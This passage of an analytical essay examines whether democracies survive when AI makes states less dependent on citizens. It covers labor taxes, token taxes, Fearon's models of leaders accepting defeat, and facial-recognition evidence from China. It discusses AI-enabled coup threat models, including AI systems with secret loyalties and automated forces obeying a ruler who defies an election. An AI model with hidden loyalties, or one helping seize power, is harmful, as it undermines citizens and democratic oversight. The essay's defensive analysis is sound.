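Norway is a counterexample to the rentier argument. It has a sovereign wealth fund of more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest, capable bureaucracy when it found oil. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, cites Botswana as another country that has benefited from its resources.

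Norway is good evidence that a large windfall need not corrupt a strong democracy, but it does not show what happens when a state can do without its people. By Drago and Laine's own figures, oil brings in about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Most of Norway's other revenue depends on people who work, and so do its hospitals, schools and army.

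Pensioners are another counterexample, and they suggest that a group can get a government's attention without being economically valuable to it. Most pensioners do no paid work and will never serve in an army, but politicians court them because they vote. British governments, for example, have generally raised the state pension since 2011 by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent.

The reply is that other people's leverage protects pensioners. They vote in the same elections as workers, so a government that wanted to take away their votes would have to attack a system that workers also rely on, and many of those workers have elderly parents. If AI made everyone as dispensable to the state as pensioners are, nobody would be left to provide this protection. The example of pensioners therefore refutes the claim that governments serve only those who pay for them, but it leaves open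 whether elections would last if the state didn't need its population, a situation no democracy has yet been in.

### How much states still depend on workers

Rich democracies are still far from being funded by AI instead of taxpayers. Personal income taxes and social security contributions each bring in roughly a quarter of tax revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, so labor's share is probably a little under half, not counting sales taxes paid out of wages. In the United States, income and payroll taxes brought in more than four fifths of federal revenue in fiscal year 2025. Corporate taxes, through which Drago and Laine expect states to collect AI money, made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022.

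Labor's share of output also matters because it limits how much tax governments can collect from work. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 54.1 percent for the United States.

The next stage of automation may not make governments rich either. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models European countries, which tax labor more heavily than capital. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and the economy grows by 12 percent. The paper's equations imply that labor's share of income falls by less than 5 points. Tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy, and if public services keep up with demand, the deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of value added. Governments can avoid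 this by letting services lag behind demand. If services do not grow at all, the deficit falls by 1.5 points.

A government short of money has more reason to bargain with its taxpayers than one living on a windfall. It becomes a rentier only if it can collect much more from AI, which is harder for countries whose AI is foreign-owned. In Bastani and colleagues' model, foreign ownership of the new capital raises the deficit even if services do not grow. Their scenario is modest, however, and AI that could do most jobs would move far more income away from labor.

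### Taxing AI

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, want researchers to work on collecting that money through a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes. AI companies charge by the token, and a 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar of tokens sold to final users. The customer's country of residence would receive the money, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit too. Cloud computing firms would check the AI companies' token counts. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable checks do not exist yet, and that firms could avoid the tax by running models on their own machines.

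The tax would replace lost revenue, but it would also make the state depend on AI. Irwin and colleagues warn that states which earn most of their revenue by taxing AI will lose their incentive to look after citizens. They propose passing the tax early, while governments still have that incentive. Acting early would secure the money, but it would not give later governments a reason to spend it on the public.

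The design helps a little, because a tax on final consumption brings in money only if people can afford to buy AI services. But if people live on state payments, the government is taxing money it handed out. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar concern that redistribution in general can leave people dependent on the state. A government could instead give citizens shares in AI companies and tax the dividends. People would then have an income that did not depend on the government's goodwill, and if Martin is right about losses, they would watch more closely how it spent their taxes.

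## Whether a ruler with automated security forces has to accept defeat

Citizens who watch their money closely can punish a bad government only if a ruler who loses the vote leaves office. Barro and Ferejohn assumed that he would. But a defeated president usually still commands the army after the count, and no authority above the state can remove him. He leaves because of what he expects to happen if he stays, and automated security forces could change that expectation.

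### Why defeated rulers leave

Many politicians leave office when they lose because they believe in democracy, but theorists have asked whether elections could also survive politicians who don't. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that democracy is stable only if respecting its limits is in rulers' interests, and that this depends on citizens acting together. A ruler who violates one group's rights can survive if the other groups don't resist. He holds back if he expects every group to resist an attack on any of them, but groups that want different things struggle to coordinate such resistance.

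In the models in James Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011), rulers choose whether to hold elections and respect the results, and citizens choose whether to rebel. If citizens can force a ruler to hold elections by threatening revolt, why don't they use that threat to get good government directly? Fearon's explanation is that elections make it easier for citizens to coordinate a revolt.

Fearon argues that each person sees only how the government has treated her. Someone it has robbed does not know whether enough others have suffered too, so she does not protest. An election combines everyone's experience into one public result. The electoral calendar also helps, because everyone notices when a scheduled election does not take place.

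A simple version of the model in Fearon's 2006 draft of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* shows how much the losses from rebelling matter. It treats the public as a single citizen who can always unseat the ruler by rebelling, but who loses something each time she does. Suppose the ruler has 100 to divide each term, bad luck wipes out the citizen's share one term in five, and a payoff next term is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now. The citizen cannot tell bad luck from theft, so without elections she has to rebel after every bad term to keep the ruler honest. With elections, she can vote him out instead and rebel only if he refuses to leave.

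By Fearon's formulas, an honest ruler hands over 72 each term with or without elections. Elections spare the citizen the cost of rebelling, which she would otherwise bear in one term out of five. They also keep her threat to rebel credible at higher costs. Without elections she would stop rebelling once it cost more than about 185, but with them she would still rebel at a cost of 500, because she would get nothing from then on if she let a defeated ruler stay.

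The 72 that the ruler hands over does not depend on the cost of rebelling. If surveillance raised that cost from 50 to 500, he would still hand over 72 and leave office when he lost. At about 518, the threat of rebellion would stop being credible, and he could keep everything and stay in office. Fearon does not discuss surveillance, and his model treats the public as a single citizen, but his formulas imply that good government and peaceful handovers are poor evidence that the threat of rebellion is still strong.

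Fearon considers two ways this arrangement can break down. In the first, a ruling faction controls the army and would rather fight than leave. The winners could promise it money or protection, but it may not trust them to deliver. The second is subtle fraud, such as padding the count in a few districts, which gives people no clear signal to resist. Election monitors can help by announcing that a vote was unfair. Fearon cites Susan Hyde's study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which monitors went to polling stations more or less at random. The incumbent's first-round vote was almost 6 percent lower at the stations they visited.

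### When defiance pays

A simple condition brings these considerations together. It is an illustration and does not come from Fearon or Weingast. Let q be the chance that a defeated ruler who refuses to leave gets away with it, V the value of staying, P the penalty if he fails, and L the value of leaving peacefully. He defies the result if

qV − (1 − q)P > L, which means q > (L + P)/(V + P).

| Case | Defiance pays if q is above |
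|---|---|
| V = 100, P = 50, L = 20 | 0.47 |
| Office worth twice as much (V = 200) | 0.28 |
| V = 200, and the loser may win again (L = 50) | 0.40 |
| V = 100, and prison awaits him if he leaves (L = −30) | 0.13 |
| V = 100, and a harsher penalty for failed defiance (P = 100) | 0.60 |

The second row reverses a result from Ferejohn's model, in which a more valuable office gives voters more leverage. That result holds if the ruler is certain to leave after losing an election. If he can choose whether to leave, a more valuable office also gives him more reason to stay. The value of office, V, will rise if AI brings the state a lot of revenue that doesn't come from taxes.

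The third row corresponds to Fearon's remedy for a faction that controls the army, which is a party system in which today's losers may win later. This gives the losers less reason to fight, but Fearon notes that it also weakens electoral control, as it did when Ferejohn allowed defeated parties to return.

Automated forces could undermine this remedy before anyone misuses them. An incumbent who hands them over has to trust that his rival will not use them to stay in power for good. If he doubts it, his chance of returning is worth less, L falls, and he has more reason to refuse to leave office. Two parties that would both prefer to keep taking turns could end up fighting over who controls the forces.

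In Adam Przeworski's theory, which Fearon summarizes, whether a party accepts defeat also depends on the balance of force. Suppose a party wins 30 percent of elections, and fighting for permanent power would destroy 40 percent of what there is to govern. The party does better by accepting elections unless its chance of winning the fight is above one half. Fearon objects that parties could share power just as well by tossing coins, so the theory does not explain why anyone holds elections. But once elections exist, the comparison between accepting them and fighting still matters, and a party that controlled the only automated army could expect to win most fights.

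### Fewer people who can refuse

A ruler who ignores an election needs other people to break the law with him. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but 190 members met there and voted to end it. The army's special warfare commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon lifted martial law within hours. Although he was not defying an election result, a ruler who did so would need the same obedience from his forces.

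In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. Soldiers and police may turn on a government that harms the people they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and a ruler may want it without planning a coup. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate because their rivals do, and because AI systems that stay under control do not take bribes or build a following of their own.

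Defiance is more likely to succeed when it depends on fewer people. Suppose it succeeds only if five commanders all obey, and each obeys with a probability of 0.8. If they decide independently, the chance that all five obey is about 0.33, which is too low to make defiance worthwhile in the first row of the table. If automation cuts the number of commanders needed to two, the chance rises to 0.64, which is high enough. Real commanders watch one another, so one commander's decision to obey or refuse can lead others to do the same.

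Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) center their argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* on this loss of human cooperation. Seizing power has always taken many helpers, and AI could replace them. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of an institution, systems with built-in secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable AI. A head of government has the easiest route to openly loyal systems, because he can have the state buy forces that answer to him and justify the purchase as modernization.

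### Strikes and protests

Civilians can also make a country ungovernable. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920, workers held a general strike, civil servants refused to cooperate, and the putsch collapsed within days. If AI had run the ministries and power stations, the strike would have disrupted much less.

Strikes and protests are partly substitutes. People can strike when protesting is dangerous, and they can still protest when few of them have work that matters. AI could weaken both at once. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government. This would also damage the coordination that Fearon relies on. Even if everyone knows that an election has been canceled, people may stay at home if they expect the police to identify everyone who protests.

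### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI suppresses protest comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. The episodes came from a database of news reports and included public demands and threats as well as protests.

Beraja and colleagues found that police bought more AI in the three months after unrest. Places with a lot of AI therefore often have a lot of unrest, which makes a direct comparison misleading. To get around this, they used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police don't control. They estimated which weather conditions made unrest more likely, then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

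An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI in a prefecture (usually a city and its surrounding area) cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. When police bought cameras along with the AI, a similar increase cut it by half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

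The evidence is good but not conclusive. Although the weather was random, the police chose whether to buy AI, so some other feature of the places that bought it could explain part of the result. The simplest estimate for AI without cameras is only just distinguishable from zero, though it becomes firmer when Beraja and colleagues allow for differences in population. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

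Facial-recognition AI may also weaken the power of security forces to refuse orders. A year after a police department bought it, the department was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. As a result, fewer officers have to face a crowd and decide whether to obey.

These findings apply only partly to democracies. Facial recognition deters people because of what the police can do to those they identify, and China has no independent courts or opposition press to restrain the police. In a democracy, the same cameras would frighten fewer people as long as judges could free those arrested. But a ruler who defied an election would probably attack the courts too, and the cameras would already be in place.

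The size of the protest also matters. Most of the unrest in the Chinese data was local, whereas a stolen national election could bring out millions. Police cannot arrest millions even if they can name them all, but they could pick out the organizers, or stop the first few thousand from gathering so that others don't follow. The study cannot show whether either tactic would work on a national protest. It also ends in 2020, and AI has since become far better at sorting through video and messages.

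### How far armies have automated

Surveillance is further along than automated force. The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) cites activists who say that drones able to choose and strike targets by themselves have been used in a few conflicts, but that no army has deployed them widely. Rulers therefore still need large numbers of soldiers and police, and automation has probably raised q very little so far.

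According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the US Defense Department is setting up a command that will unite its drone programs. A November 30 memo sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. A single command may be efficient, but it also reduces the number of officers whose refusal could stop a president from misusing the drones.

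International law offers little protection for now. On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the proposal. The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement.

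Even a binding agreement might not help voters much. The convention covers armed conflict, and its amended text excludes riots and similar internal disturbances. A ruler could comply with it and still send armed drones against a crowd protesting a stolen election. An agreement might do more good indirectly, by discouraging armies from building weapons that need no human operator.

### Who could still stop him

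Automated forces still need people to repair the drones, update the software and keep the data centers running, and a private company may do much of this work. These workers could refuse, as soldiers do. But there are fewer of them, they may work far from the protesters, and a ruler can vet a few hundred engineers more thoroughly than an army. Their refusal would also take longer to have an effect if the machines can operate for weeks without them.

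Other institutions also make it harder for a ruler to defy an election result. A court ruling that the president has lost gives the public something to rally around, because everyone learns of it at once, just as everyone notices a missed election. Federalism adds governments with their own forces. In the United States, the states run elections and have their own police, and governors command the National Guard until the president calls it into federal service. A president who controlled all the automated forces could overwhelm the states' forces, so this protection depends partly on whether the states have comparable technology.

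Rules could also limit who can command the machines. Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct a large army of AI systems. They also want developers to build systems that refuse to help with coups, and to check them for secret loyalties. Splitting control would restore some of the check on rulers that automation removes, since a ruler would again need several people to agree.

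Well-designed machines might even be safer than soldiers. A frightened conscript may fire on a crowd, whereas an AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse them everywhere, and q would fall. But because every machine runs the same software, someone who altered it could turn the whole force at once, while a ruler has to win over a human army one officer at a time. Control over updates therefore matters as much as the original design, and it should not belong to the person whose orders the system may have to refuse.

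Programming the machines to obey the lawful commander would not be enough, because a defeated ruler can still hold that position. An American president who loses in November remains commander in chief until January 20, about eleven weeks later. The rules would have to list the orders that the machines must refuse even from the lawful commander, such as orders to seize ballots or keep legislators out of their chamber. They would also have to state who certifies the winner and when the winner takes command. People would have to settle these rules before the election, because afterward one side would have a reason to want them unclear.
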